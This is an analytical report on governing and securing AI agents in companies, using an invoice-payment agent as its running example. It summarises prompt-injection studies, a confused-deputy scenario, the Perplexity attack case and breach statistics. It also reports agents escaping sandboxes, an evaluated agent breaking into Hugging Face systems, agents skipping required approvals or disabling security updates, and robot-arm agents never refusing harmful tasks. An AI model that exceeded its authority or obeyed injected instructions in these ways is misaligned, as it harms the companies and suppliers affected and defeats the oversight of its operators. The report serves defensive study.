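Costa and colleagues used only three general policies, so a new task does not necessarily need a new policy. But somebody still has to label the data, and the obvious label may be wrong. For example, Costa and colleagues treat an e-mail's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although somebody may have shared it more widely.

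Letting a model write the policies may weaken them. In *CapLite*'s tests, three systems in which a model writes security rules or plans completed 35% to 41% of tasks under attack, versus about 29% for CapLite, but they let through between 214 and 676 attacks. For payments, a company probably already has rules about who may approve what and can start with those.

#### Leaks through permitted channels

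In the DelegateGuard tests, the code-review agent had narrow permissions but still leaked secrets in the comments it was supposed to post. Network limits have the same weakness because they check only the connection. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that CaMeL helps here because it also checks where the data in each call came from.

Labels don't stop every leak, though. Suppose the agent e-mails a supplier only when a confidential budget has money left. The message may contain nothing secret, but its arrival reveals that money is left. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES doesn't prevent this. Stopping all such leaks would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the agent reads confidential data.

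A company can reduce these leaks by limiting how much information each decision carries. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, but 34 of them can convey a ten-digit account number, so a careful policy would also limit how many questions the agent can ask about the same data.

#### Flaws in the enforcing software

The software that enforces a limit can contain mistakes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises the choice of Python because some of its features make it hard to prove where information can flow. The SC Media article says that agents have escaped from sandboxes, sometimes without anyone telling them to. AuthorityGate (2026) reports that Microsoft researchers used hostile text to take over a machine running Semantic Kernel, one of the company's agent frameworks.

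A developer who finds a bug in a policy check can fix it, and the fix will work however an attacker words the next attempt. Training a model to resist one attack doesn't ensure that it will resist the next. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to keep protection mechanisms small also applies, since a list of accounts is easier to inspect than CaMeL's interpreter.

The invoice company could use CaMeL and still keep the spending cap and the list of verified accounts in the payment service. If an attacker found a flaw in CaMeL's interpreter, both limits would still apply, as long as the interpreter had no permission to change them.

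## Governance of agents in an organisation

Someone at the company can still change the payment service's spending cap and its list of verified accounts. If a supplier demands $12,000 on a Friday afternoon, the quickest way to pay may be to raise the $10,000 cap. The payment service can enforce whatever cap is set, but it can't check whether the cap is sensible or whether the person changing it should be allowed to.

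Governance is the set of decisions, duties and records that establish what an agent may do, who owns it, who can stop it and who is accountable for it. If an agent may make payments of up to $10,000, for example, the payment service that blocks larger ones is a technical control. Governance means that someone chose that limit for a reason, that only the finance director may raise it, and that she reviews it on a set date and is accountable for payments made under it.

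A payment limit written in a policy document has no effect until someone enters it in the payment service. The service then enforces it even if everyone has forgotten who chose it. But an engineer who raises the limit to $50,000 for one urgent invoice may never lower it again if that isn't anyone's job.

### Eight decisions

OpenAI advises companies to keep an inventory of their agents, including pilots, with each agent's accountable owner, business purpose, possible actions, and the systems and data it can reach. A deployment also needs decisions about limits, reviews and emergencies. The invoice company might decide as follows:

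| Decision | Possible answer for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Inventory | A register lists the agent, its tools, and the people and other agents that rely on its output |
| Owner | The head of accounts payable, by name |
| Purpose | Paying approved invoices, but not signing or renewing contracts |
| Authority | $10,000 per weekly batch, to verified accounts only |
| Approval points | The clerk approves the first payment to any new account |
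| Review triggers | A new tool, new data, a different model, or six months since the last review |
| Power to stop | The clerk and the security team can each halt the agent and revoke its credentials |
| Incident duties | The security team investigates, the owner informs affected suppliers, and the finance director decides when the agent may restart |

The inventory is hard to maintain because employees can start agents on their own computers. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the institute's identity specialists, warns that such agents often use the employee's own account and are difficult to record centrally. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend regularly comparing the inventory with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't listed. If unregistered agents worked as well as registered ones, employees would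 have little reason to register theirs.

The agencies also want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, an agent that considered a subscription renewal to be routine could skip the required approval.

The company needs to decide in advance who may stop the invoice agent, because stopping it also stops payments to honest suppliers. A junior employee who notices something odd on a Saturday may hesitate to stop the agent if nobody has told her she can. OpenAI recommends documenting who responds, how they stop unsafe work and what must happen before the agent resumes. It also recommends running drills before giving agents broad autonomy, including drills for a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

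### The procurement agent

The agencies' guidance, published on 1 May 2026, describes a hypothetical organisation that has made almost none of these decisions. The organisation uses an agent to manage procurement approvals and vendor communication. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, e-mail and contract repositories, and it evaluates these permissions only at launch. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output.

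An attacker who compromises a low-risk tool in an agent's workflow can use the agent's excessive privileges to change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed each action. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners call this a confused deputy, and blame excessive privileges, implicit trust and weak identity controls. Each of these weaknesses results from the organisation's failure to make a decision.

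#### Broad access

The organisation granted the agent broad access because it was convenient, without deciding which powers the job required. Approving a purchase and rewriting a signed contract are different powers, and an owner with a written purpose for the agent would have had to justify letting it rewrite contracts.

#### One review at launch

Nobody decided what would trigger another review of the procurement agent. OpenAI suggests reviewing an agent when it gains new tools, data access, autonomy or execution environments. Those triggers would have missed that the agent became more dangerous as other agents began to rely on it, even if its own permissions stayed the same. The organisation also needed to review it whenever somebody connected another system to its output.

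#### Reliance by other agents

No one decided whether other agents could act on this agent's word "approved". Their owners may have assumed that the procurement team vouched for the agent's output, while the procurement team may not have known that anyone was using it. A register of which agents relied on which others would have revealed the problem. The organisation could then have told the other agents to look up approvals in the purchasing system.

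#### The minor tool

Someone presumably rated the tool low-risk because of what it did on its own. A tool that looks up delivery dates can't approve a payment, but it can return text to an agent that can approve one. The organisation needed someone to assess each tool by the authority of the agent using it. The agencies recommend a regularly verified list of approved tools and versions, which at least gives a reviewer a reason to look at each one.

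#### Plausible logs

Nobody had decided what the log entries needed to show or who would read them. The entries accurately recorded the agent's changes to the contracts. If the organisation had required every change to cite a purchasing request, the attacker's changes would have cited none, or a false one that a reviewer could check. Someone also needed to decide what would raise an alert, such as a payment on a contract that the agent had amended the same day.

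These decisions would have helped only if software had enforced them. The agencies invented the case to illustrate their advice, so it isn't evidence of how often such failures happen. But the PocketOS deletion is a real example of overly broad access.

### Five categories of risk

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners divide the risks of agents into five categories:

- Privilege risks: an agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker steals or imitates its identity. One example is a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only the requesting user's.
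- Design and configuration risks: the organisation sets the system up insecurely, for instance by checking permissions only at start-up.
- Behaviour risks: an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require a restart.
- Structural risks: failures spread through the connections between agents and tools. Agents might keep handing one another vague subtasks until the system runs short of resources, then accept one another's invented results as true.
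- Accountability risks: nobody can establish what caused an outcome or who is responsible. Several agents might each make part of a payment decision and leave fragments of it in separate logs.

The agencies use the procurement case to illustrate privilege risks, but it also involves a single check at launch, agents relying on one another, and misleading logs. A company that assigned each category of risk to a different team could easily miss a case like this.

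Naming an owner in advance is most useful when several agents are involved in a failure. If three agents contribute to a bad payment, investigators may never find out which one caused it, but the owner still has to answer for the payment.

### Low-risk tasks or governed autonomy

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. One of their main reasons is that evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and cover only part of what happens in real use, which they say makes reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". Standards are also immature. Until both improve, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. They also suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work, such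 as dropping a process that has little value.

OpenAI aims for what it calls "governed agent autonomy" across business systems, including payments and software development. Its case doesn't depend on the model being trustworthy, because other systems can limit what the agent does. If the payment service enforces a cap whatever the agent requests, a company can estimate the worst loss and decide whether to accept it. The company can start with a narrow purpose, check that the limits work, and then give the agent more authority. OpenAI also warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed tools. A clerk who can't use an official invoice agent might give the invoices to an AI assistant on her own computer. That assistant would have no named owner and probably no log the company could read.

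OpenAI sells agents, so it benefits if companies use them widely. The security agencies may favour caution, since people will blame them for a breach but won't credit them when agents make a company more efficient. In *Agent Security RFI*, its reply to NIST's consultation, the Washington think tank CNAS predicts that without mature frameworks, adoption will either stall through excessive caution or continue unchecked until there is a serious breach.

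The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. The agencies also recommend phased deployment, with access and autonomy increasing over time. They want human approval before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records, which suggests they expect that some agents will have access to such records. In their introduction, they acknowledge that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

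The agencies and OpenAI disagree mainly about what should happen before an agent gets more authority. The agencies want security practices, evaluation methods and standards to mature first, while OpenAI would let a company rely on evidence from its own deployment. OpenAI's approach suits capped payments to verified accounts, because the invoice company can test its cap in an afternoon by submitting payments that exceed it, and the result doesn't depend on the model. The agencies' caution is more convincing for confidential correspondence, because the company can't test nearly as well whether an agent that reads confidential mail will ever reveal some of it in a message it is allowed to send.

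The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that both agents and a person approve actions with high stakes. But the same forged e-mail may fool all the agents, and a person who gets approval requests all day may miss the forgery too.

### Dividing responsibility with the provider

A company that runs its own agents has more to secure than one that uses a provider's platform. OpenAI divides the work roughly as follows:

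| Responsibility | Company runs the agent | Provider runs the agent platform |
|---|---|---|
| Operating the model and processing the data sent to it | Provider | Provider |
| Securing the software and machines the agent runs on | Company | Provider |
| Protecting stored credentials | Company | Provider, if its platform stores them |
| Deciding who may use the agent and what data it can reach | Company | Company |
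| Deciding the agent's authority and which actions need approval | Company | Company |

The last two rows are the same in both columns, so a company still has to make those decisions after moving to a provider's platform. Some deployments combine the two arrangements. For example, a provider's agent might reach an internal database through a connector on the company's own server. The company remains responsible for the connector even though the provider's agent sends the request.

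This division of responsibility comes from a provider, which has an interest in leaving difficult decisions to customers. It is mostly reasonable, because only the customer knows who may approve its payments. It is less satisfactory when the provider's software has a flaw, because customers can't inspect every part of the platform. Researchers have found unsafe defaults and faulty checks in the coding agents of major developers. OpenAI advises security teams to find out what evidence a provider can supply about the controls it operates.

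For the invoice agent, the company might ask how quickly the provider can revoke a token, whether it announces new connector powers in advance, and which records it would hand over after an incident. In its consultation, NIST similarly asked which documentation from model developers would help others assess the security of a deployed agent.

Responsibility can also overlap. In the Salesloft Drift thefts, Salesloft stored the tokens that were stolen, while its customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts. The contract between Salesloft and a customer may settle who pays for such a loss.

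### NIST's findings and unfinished projects

NIST published its analysis of the consultation in May 2026 as AI 800-5. Riggs and colleagues found wide agreement that agents pose new security threats and that security concerns hinder adoption. Respondents wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards. According to Cybersecurity Dive, industry groups asked for reference implementations (working examples that others can copy) and a mapping of any new guidance to NIST's existing publications.

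NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (February 2026) has three parts: helping industry develop standards, removing barriers to open protocols, and researching agent authentication, identity and security evaluation. NIST says the initiative's guidelines will be voluntary.

The identity project is the most relevant to ownership and authority, but it is still at an early stage. In February, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), to ask whether such a project would be useful and what it should cover. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. By mid-November, the NCCoE had released a summary of the comments, but the project's web page, *Software and AI Agent Identity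 and Authorization*, still listed a draft project description as future work.

"SI" stands for "super intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order directed federal agencies to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The new name doesn't limit the guidance to superhuman systems.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA on 16 October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but say they may also apply to deployers.

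Under one definition, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that undermine its operator's limits or oversight, without direction from the operator or an attacker. The attack on the procurement agent would fall outside this definition, but the unrequested subscription renewal might fall within it. A company that deploys agents needs a response plan for both.

The practices also include coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. OpenAI's four stages of incident response (stop, contain, recover and learn) have no separate step for telling the people affected. The invoice company would have to add one, because suppliers can't watch for fraud unless they know that someone has their bank details.

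### Legal duties

Neither the Five Eyes guidance nor NIST's work legally requires a private company to name an owner for its agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that their guidance isn't legal advice. A customer can make such guidance binding by writing it into a contract, and a court may consider it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

Other laws predate today's agents but already apply to them. Under the American E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind. The invoice company therefore couldn't escape the subscription renewal just because software had agreed to it. The company would probably have to argue that the agent's action wasn't attributable to the company, which may be difficult if the company gave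 the agent its payment credentials.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when an agent handles personal data within the law's scope. A supplier's bank details are personal data if the supplier is a sole trader, but usually not if it is a large company. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data must protect it with appropriate technical and organisational measures. It must generally notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If a provider runs the agent on the organisation's behalf, the provider must tell the organisation about a breach without undue delay, but the organisation still has to notify the regulator. If nobody has assigned incident duties in advance, working out who does what could easily use up most of the 72 hours.

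The EU's AI Act will also require organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign human oversight to competent people, monitor the systems and keep their logs for at least six months. These duties don't apply yet. An agent that screens job applicants would generally count as high-risk, but one that only pays approved invoices probably would not.

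## Whether governance or capability separates safe deployments from unsafe ones

Governance measures such as named owners, reviews and incident drills cost money, and so do better models, so a company with a limited budget has to decide which to fund first. Some writers on agents would start with governance because they think it does more than model capability to determine which agents a company can leave unattended.

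### Two versions of the claim

One version of the argument is about security and holds that governance explains who suffers harm. Dave Chatterjee makes this case without data in *The Agentic Governance Gap* (2026), a column published by INFORMS, a professional society for operations research. He predicts that the organisations that succeed with agents "will not be distinguished by which AI models they adopted". He expects the others to learn after an incident that an agent had collected permissions nobody had reviewed, and that stopping it took hours instead of seconds. He argues that older approval procedures assume a person stands between a system's recommendation and its consequences, but that companies adopt agents to remove that person.

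There is also a commercial argument for governance. In Extreme Networks' *The Hidden Cost of Autonomous AI*, Markus Nispel, the company's chief technology officer for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, calls governance "the real competitive advantage". A company that can limit its agents and trace their mistakes can safely hand over more work, so it gets more out of the same model. Nispel wants agents to earn authority in phases, starting with suggestions that people carry out and ending with independent decisions across complex workflows.

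Extreme Networks and IBM would both benefit if customers believed their claims, though this doesn't mean the claims are wrong. Extreme Networks sells network infrastructure, and Nispel writes that most companies' existing technology isn't ready for autonomous agents. IBM, whose breach figures often appear in these arguments, sells security products and advises companies to control their agents' identities.

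Claims about safety and claims about competitive advantage need separate evidence. A company that lets its agents do almost nothing may suffer very few losses but gain no advantage, while a reckless competitor may earn more for years before something goes wrong.

### Whether competitors run similar models

The security version of the argument is based on the premise that competitors can buy similar models, so the model can't explain why one company suffers more harm than another. Its other claims are that more capable models don't resist attacks well enough to make up for weak limits, and that better governance reduces losses.

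Companies have access to similar models. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* describes Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers frontier models from several providers through one interface. A company doesn't have to train its own model to match a competitor's.

But two competitors that can buy the same models could easily have agents of very different quality, because they may not choose the same ones. An agent that reads a million routine messages a month may run on a cheap model because the best one would cost too much. Mellafe Zuvic groups models partly by cost and treats the cheaper ones as suitable for high-volume work, although this is an inference from prices and doesn't establish what any company runs.

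The claim that governance separates safe deployments from unsafe ones is only worth testing if governance means the limits, approvals, reviews and duties that a company puts around a given model. If governance includes every decision a company makes about its agents, such as choosing a cheap model, the claim becomes almost true by definition, because nearly any difference between two deployments results from somebody's decision.

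### Capability and resistance to attack

In "Capability Gates Are Not Authorization", Mellafe Zuvic reports how often 27 models attempted an unauthorized tool call after reading hostile text. The 12 cheaper models had an average attempt rate of 0.603, about 3.2 times the 0.189 average for the 15 flagship models. Two of the cheaper models, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air, made the attempt every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did.

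This evidence for buying a better model has several weaknesses. Both groups contained models with unusually high rates, and the comparison has no paired confidence interval to show how much of the gap could be due to chance. The test software blocked the calls, so the figures count attempts rather than losses. Price is only a rough guide to capability. Mellafe Zuvic's own tool, ScopeGate, stops such calls, which is a reason for independent researchers to repeat the comparison.

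Even at face value, a rate of 0.189 means the average flagship model attempted the attacker's action almost one time in five. The result suggests that better models help but that relying on them would still be unwise.

The wording of the attack mattered about as much as the price of the model. In separate tests, Mellafe Zuvic compared a crude malicious request with one that presented the same action as necessary for the user's task. The second wording raised the attempt rate from 2.7% to 45.9% for Mistral Large and from 28.3% to 100% for GLM-4.7.

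#### Contests with human attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared robustness with capability more directly. In a public contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models across 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and usually also hide this from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

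Capability was measured by scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Attackers tended to do slightly worse against models with higher scores, but the correlation between score and attack success rate (−0.31) wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.3).

Thirteen models are too few to prove that capability doesn't matter. By a standard calculation, the data are compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to about 0.3. Among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones did better. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5.

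Differences between model families were larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on a model's family and training than on its raw capability.

Forty-four attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 also worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. An attacker who beats the best model therefore has a good chance against the rest, so it is risky to rely on a competitor's weaker model to attract all the attacks.

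In an earlier contest, held in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes the contest, likewise reports limited correlation between a model's robustness and its size, its capability or the computing power it spends on reasoning. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and scored better on capability tests, but it was not proportionally more robust. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) tested 34 models with attacks collected from the public and also found no correlation between size and security.

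#### Newer tests and a wider range of models

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 40 long tasks, such as fixing bugs and deploying software. They hid malicious instructions where an agent would find them while working, including in file names, settings files and terminal output. A language model judged whether each attack had influenced the agent's actions. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded, and the rate for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. The correlation between a model's attack success rate and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28, close to the figure from the 2026 contest.

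The number of steps a model took on ordinary tasks predicted its vulnerability better, with a correlation of about 0.50. But for any single model, longer runs weren't hijacked more often, so making an agent finish sooner might not help.

The operator's actions also made a large difference. Nguyen and colleagues tested defenses on a subset of cases where attacks worked unusually well. Adding security instructions to the prompt reduced the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, while off-the-shelf safety classifiers left it at about 44%. An operator can write such instructions for any model, but they work only if the model follows them, and they made some models noticeably less useful.

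*When the Manual Lies* (2026) found that greater capability could make a model less safe. When the researchers put malicious instructions in tool descriptions, the five most capable models followed them in more than 89% of cases. Some weaker models failed safely because they couldn't complete the attack's several steps. The paper treats GPT-4o as the leading model for reasoning, which was badly out of date by May 2026, so its results are weak evidence about the best current models.

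Greater capability could make a deployment safer or less safe. A more capable model may be better at noticing that a sentence in an invoice doesn't come from the clerk, but if it fails to notice, it is also better at carrying out a complicated instruction. Developers can train a model to resist hostile text, but that is separate from making it good at science questions.

Tests of recent models leave little doubt that the choice of model can matter a great deal. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) hid attacks in technical documents and found that they succeeded an average of 89.7% of the time against the small Qwen2.5-7B and 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5. The largest differences in the experiment were between models. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) found that agents using GPT-5.6 and Claude models were nearly immune to one fixed attack, while those using GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro were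 more susceptible.

However, Sonnet 5 has a serious weakness that its average doesn't show. Attacks that tried to make it falsify information succeeded 45% of the time, although attacks that told it to override its instructions never succeeded.

*On Task, Off Track* (2026) reports a similar problem with several current models. It compared attacks on a fixed target with "near-target" attacks, which aim for a result close to what the user asked for. On AgentDojo, single attempts at the fixed target succeeded 0.7% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 0.8% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.5% against Kimi K3. Near-target attacks that sought an incorrect result succeeded 3.4% of the time against Opus 5, 13.7% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 6.2% against Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol looked about as robust as Opus 5 in the first test but about four times as vulnerable in the second.

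An attacker might find it easier to get the invoice agent to pay a slightly wrong amount than to send money to a stranger. Buyers who compare models on a single overall rate could choose the wrong model for their work.

The second step of the argument is therefore only partly right. General capability is a poor guide to robustness, and developers acknowledge in their own system cards that even the most robust models sometimes fail. But models differ so much in robustness that a company's choice of model still matters.

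### Harm without an attacker

An agent that resists attacks can still cause harm when nobody is attacking it. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated agent security incidents and tested five models on them. All five caused more harm in the cases without an attacker than in those with untrusted instructions, such as a prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in none of the 138 sessions with untrusted instructions, but in 26% of the sessions without an attacker. GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 32% of the sessions with unchecked authority and 7% of those with untrusted instructions.

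In 108 of 166 logged sessions, the injected text did reach the model, so attacks that never arrived explain only part of the gap.

The researchers also looked for causes by changing one element of an incident and rerunning it. For example, if removing the attacker's text at least halved the harm, they counted the text as a cause. An attacker's text met that test in only 13 of the 208 harmful sessions. In 94 of the 118 sessions with a known cause, either the task asked for the harmful step or the agent never saw the hazard.

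These findings support the governance side more strongly than the contests do. A more capable model can't account for a hazard that nothing it reads reveals, as when a deletion command doesn't mention that the volume holds live data. A limit in the storage service would still work. But the proportions depend on which incidents the researchers chose to recreate, and a company can't infer from them what share of its own losses would involve an attacker.

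A better model might also prevent some of this harm. If a task requires a harmful step, a model with good judgment could stop and ask. Whether it does depends on its training and the agent's instructions as well as its capability.

### Capability and the size of the harm

Capability also affects how much a misdirected agent can do. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested how coding agents that control robotic arms respond to openly harmful requests and injected instructions. GPT-6 Astra reached an unsafe state in 72% of episodes at low reasoning effort, 75% at medium and 94% at high. No model refused a task or asked for confirmation, even when the request was explicitly harmful.

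The comparison is useful because reasoning effort increased while the model and its training stayed the same. The extra reasoning mostly helped the model finish the task. However, the setting was unusual, and a model that never refuses will cause more harm as it becomes more competent. If more reasoning also led to more refusals, the result could be the opposite.

In July 2026, an AI agent undergoing an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face's production systems, as Akamai and others have described.

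A more capable invoice agent could do more with the same permissions, such as finding an overlooked way to change a supplier's details or noticing that the calendar can be used to send messages. A company that upgrades only its model may therefore make a hijack less likely but more damaging. This is a good reason to keep a change of model among the company's review triggers.

### One attacker and three companies

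The third step is the claim that better governance leads to smaller losses. Perplexity published a rare comparison on 2 December 2026. It reported that one attacker's AI agent had failed to break into Perplexity's systems but had broken into those of two other companies. The attacker wanted credentials for using frontier models through Bedrock.

The agent probed Perplexity for about two weeks in late October and early November, according to Help Net Security. At its busiest, it sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, and it used more than 40 disposable accounts to avoid being blocked. It tried to make Perplexity's servers fetch internal addresses that provide credentials, and it guessed at the locations of files that might contain secrets. Perplexity says none of these attempts worked.

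One of the checks that stopped the attacker follows Saltzer and Schroeder's rule against relying on earlier checks. The attacker used web addresses that looked harmless when first examined but then pointed to an internal location. In The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026), Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, explains that the company's software checks the address when it connects, so the switch made no difference.

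Perplexity then found files on the attacker's own server describing work against the two other companies, which it hasn't named.

| Company | What the agent found | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | No usable weakness | No private data or credentials |
| First unnamed company | A customer's OAuth token in deleted code history, which still worked | Administrator control of that customer's workspace, and cloud credentials without permission to use Bedrock |
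| Second unnamed company | An exposed management interface on a demonstration system | About 15 hours of running commands and collecting passwords and other secrets, but no access to Bedrock |

These differences fit the governance argument well. The old token should have been revoked, and the demonstration system should have been closed or protected. Narrow permissions also seem to have limited the damage at the first company, where the stolen cloud credentials didn't give access to the models the attacker wanted. NDTV Profit's *'13 Minutes, 48,000 Requests'* (2026) notes that none of the three campaigns achieved its final goal and reports Srinivas's view that strong basic security still decides the outcome.

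But the account comes from Perplexity, which had an incentive to publicise an attack it stopped. Perplexity acknowledges that the server was probably only part of a larger operation, that some of the files were incomplete, and that the attacker's agent may have exaggerated its successes in its notes. Three companies are also too few to establish a pattern. Because two of them are anonymous, outsiders can't compare their size, their security budgets or how hard the attacker tried in each case.

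The attack is also only indirect evidence about agents. It targeted the companies' ordinary servers and credentials, so it doesn't show how well any of them governed their own agents or how their models compare. The checks on addresses and permissions blocked the attack, but a capable agent helped the security team discover it, since Perplexity's own agent platform first flagged the probing in its logs.

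### IBM's breach figures

IBM's annual study, the *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), covers many more companies. It puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, 12% more than the year before. Supporters of governance are more likely to quote its finding that 92% of companies with an AI-related incident had inadequate access controls for their AI systems (Joos, 2026).

The 92% needs to be compared with the share of all companies in the study that lacked adequate controls. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* also reports that only 40% of organisations in the study used access controls on their AI models, so about 60% had none, and some of the other 40% must have had inadequate ones. The 92% among companies with AI incidents would be only mildly interesting if the overall share were 85%, but much more striking if it were 65%.

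All 602 organisations in IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) had suffered a breach of some kind, so the sample can't show whether access controls prevent breaches. That would also require data from companies that weren't breached.

Investigators may also judge controls inadequate partly because of hindsight. After an incident, they look for a missing control and usually find one. A company with identical controls that nobody attacked might describe them as adequate.

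Joos also reports almost no difference between companies that used open-source models and those that used proprietary ones. This is only weak evidence that capability doesn't separate safe deployments from unsafe ones, because both categories contain strong and weak models. Incidents involving AI cost $5.33 million on average, compared with $4.70 million for others, but this is also weak evidence because it doesn't separate well-governed companies from badly governed ones.

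Anyone who treats these correlations as causes would also have to accept some that point the other way. According to IBM, breaches cost $1.93 million less at organisations that made extensive use of AI and automation in security than at those that used none. The technology may have produced that saving, or companies with generous security budgets may buy more AI and also do many other things that reduce losses.

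### Why surveys of managers can't settle it

Many claims about governance rest on what managers say about their own companies. Extreme Networks cites research in which 79% of leaders said they already treat agents as users with their own identity and controls. A manager might give that answer because the company has such a policy, even if half of its agents still use an employee's password.

Self-ratings are an even worse guide to whether governance increases profits. Suppose companies that rate their governance as "mature" in a survey also report earning more from agents. A manager whose agents have had a good year may rate both the profits and the governance highly. Profitable companies can also afford more staff to write policies and review logs, so higher profits may have led to better governance.

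Companies often tighten their controls after a security incident, so a survey might find more past incidents at companies with strong governance. Company size would also distort the results, since large companies tend to have more formal governance and attract more attackers. Surveying more managers wouldn't remove these problems.

### An illustration: fewer hijacks or smaller losses

Simple arithmetic can show how a better model and a lower limit compare when both work as intended. All the numbers here are invented.

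Suppose a hostile invoice has a 2% chance of hijacking a company's agent, and a hijacked agent can lose $200,000. For the same money, the company can either buy a model that is a tenth as likely to be hijacked or have the payment service cap the loss at $20,000. The last two columns assume that hostile invoices succeed or fail independently and that the company stops the agent after the first hijack.

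| Choice | Chance of a hijack per hostile invoice | Largest loss | Expected loss from one hostile invoice | Chance of a hijack in 100 hostile invoices | Expected loss from 100 hostile invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | $200,000 | $4,000 | 87% | $173,000 |
| Better model | 0.2% | $200,000 | $400 | 18% | $36,000 |
| Lower limit | 2% | $20,000 | $400 | 87% | $17,000 |
| Both | 0.2% | $20,000 | $40 | 18% | $3,600 |

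The expected loss from one hostile invoice is the chance of a hijack multiplied by its cost, so the improvement in governance and the improvement in capability are worth the same.

The lower limit protects better against a persistent attacker. Making each attempt ten times less likely to work reduces the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds only from 87% to 18%, while lowering the limit still makes the loss ten times smaller. The company with the better model has an 18% chance of losing $200,000, which might put a small firm out of business. The company with the lower limit will probably suffer a loss, but one it can survive.

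If the company didn't notice the hijacks and kept refilling the account, the losses would add up and the two choices would again be equal on average. The limit's advantage therefore depends partly on someone detecting the first theft and stopping the agent.

A company can also be more certain about the limit than about the chance of a hijack, because it can test the limit directly but can only estimate the chance. A new kind of attack could make last month's estimate useless. Real attempts also aren't independent, because an attacker learns from the ones that fail.

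But a cap on payments doesn't limit every kind of loss. If the agent must read confidential letters and send e-mail, a more robust model may be the best protection left. The cap can also block legitimate invoices for more than $20,000, and the table doesn't include the cost of handling them.

### A study that could decide the question

A convincing study would vary governance and the model separately in otherwise similar deployments. Researchers could recruit 400 business units that use agents to pay invoices and randomly assign them to four groups.

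| | Cheaper model | More capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Enforced limits, a named owner, regular reviews and a tested way to stop the agent | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Groups 2 and 3 should cost about the same to run. Otherwise, the researchers could produce almost any result by comparing an expensive governance programme with a minor model upgrade, or the reverse.

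Independent testers would then attack every unit with the same effort, without knowing which group it belonged to. They would use test copies of the payment systems so that no one would lose money if an attack succeeded. They would also need attacks that adapt to each unit's defences. Some tests should involve no attacker, and instead present situations such as a subscription that is about to lapse or a request based on a misunderstanding.

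The study would measure money that would have been lost, data disclosed, legitimate invoices paid and hours of staff time. Losses alone would be misleading, because an agent can avoid them by paying nobody. If group 3 had smaller losses than group 2 and paid about as many invoices, the security version of the claim would have good support, at least for payments. If group 2 did better, buyers should prioritize the choice of model. Governance might also matter most in group 4, because a more capable agent can do more with whatever authority it has.

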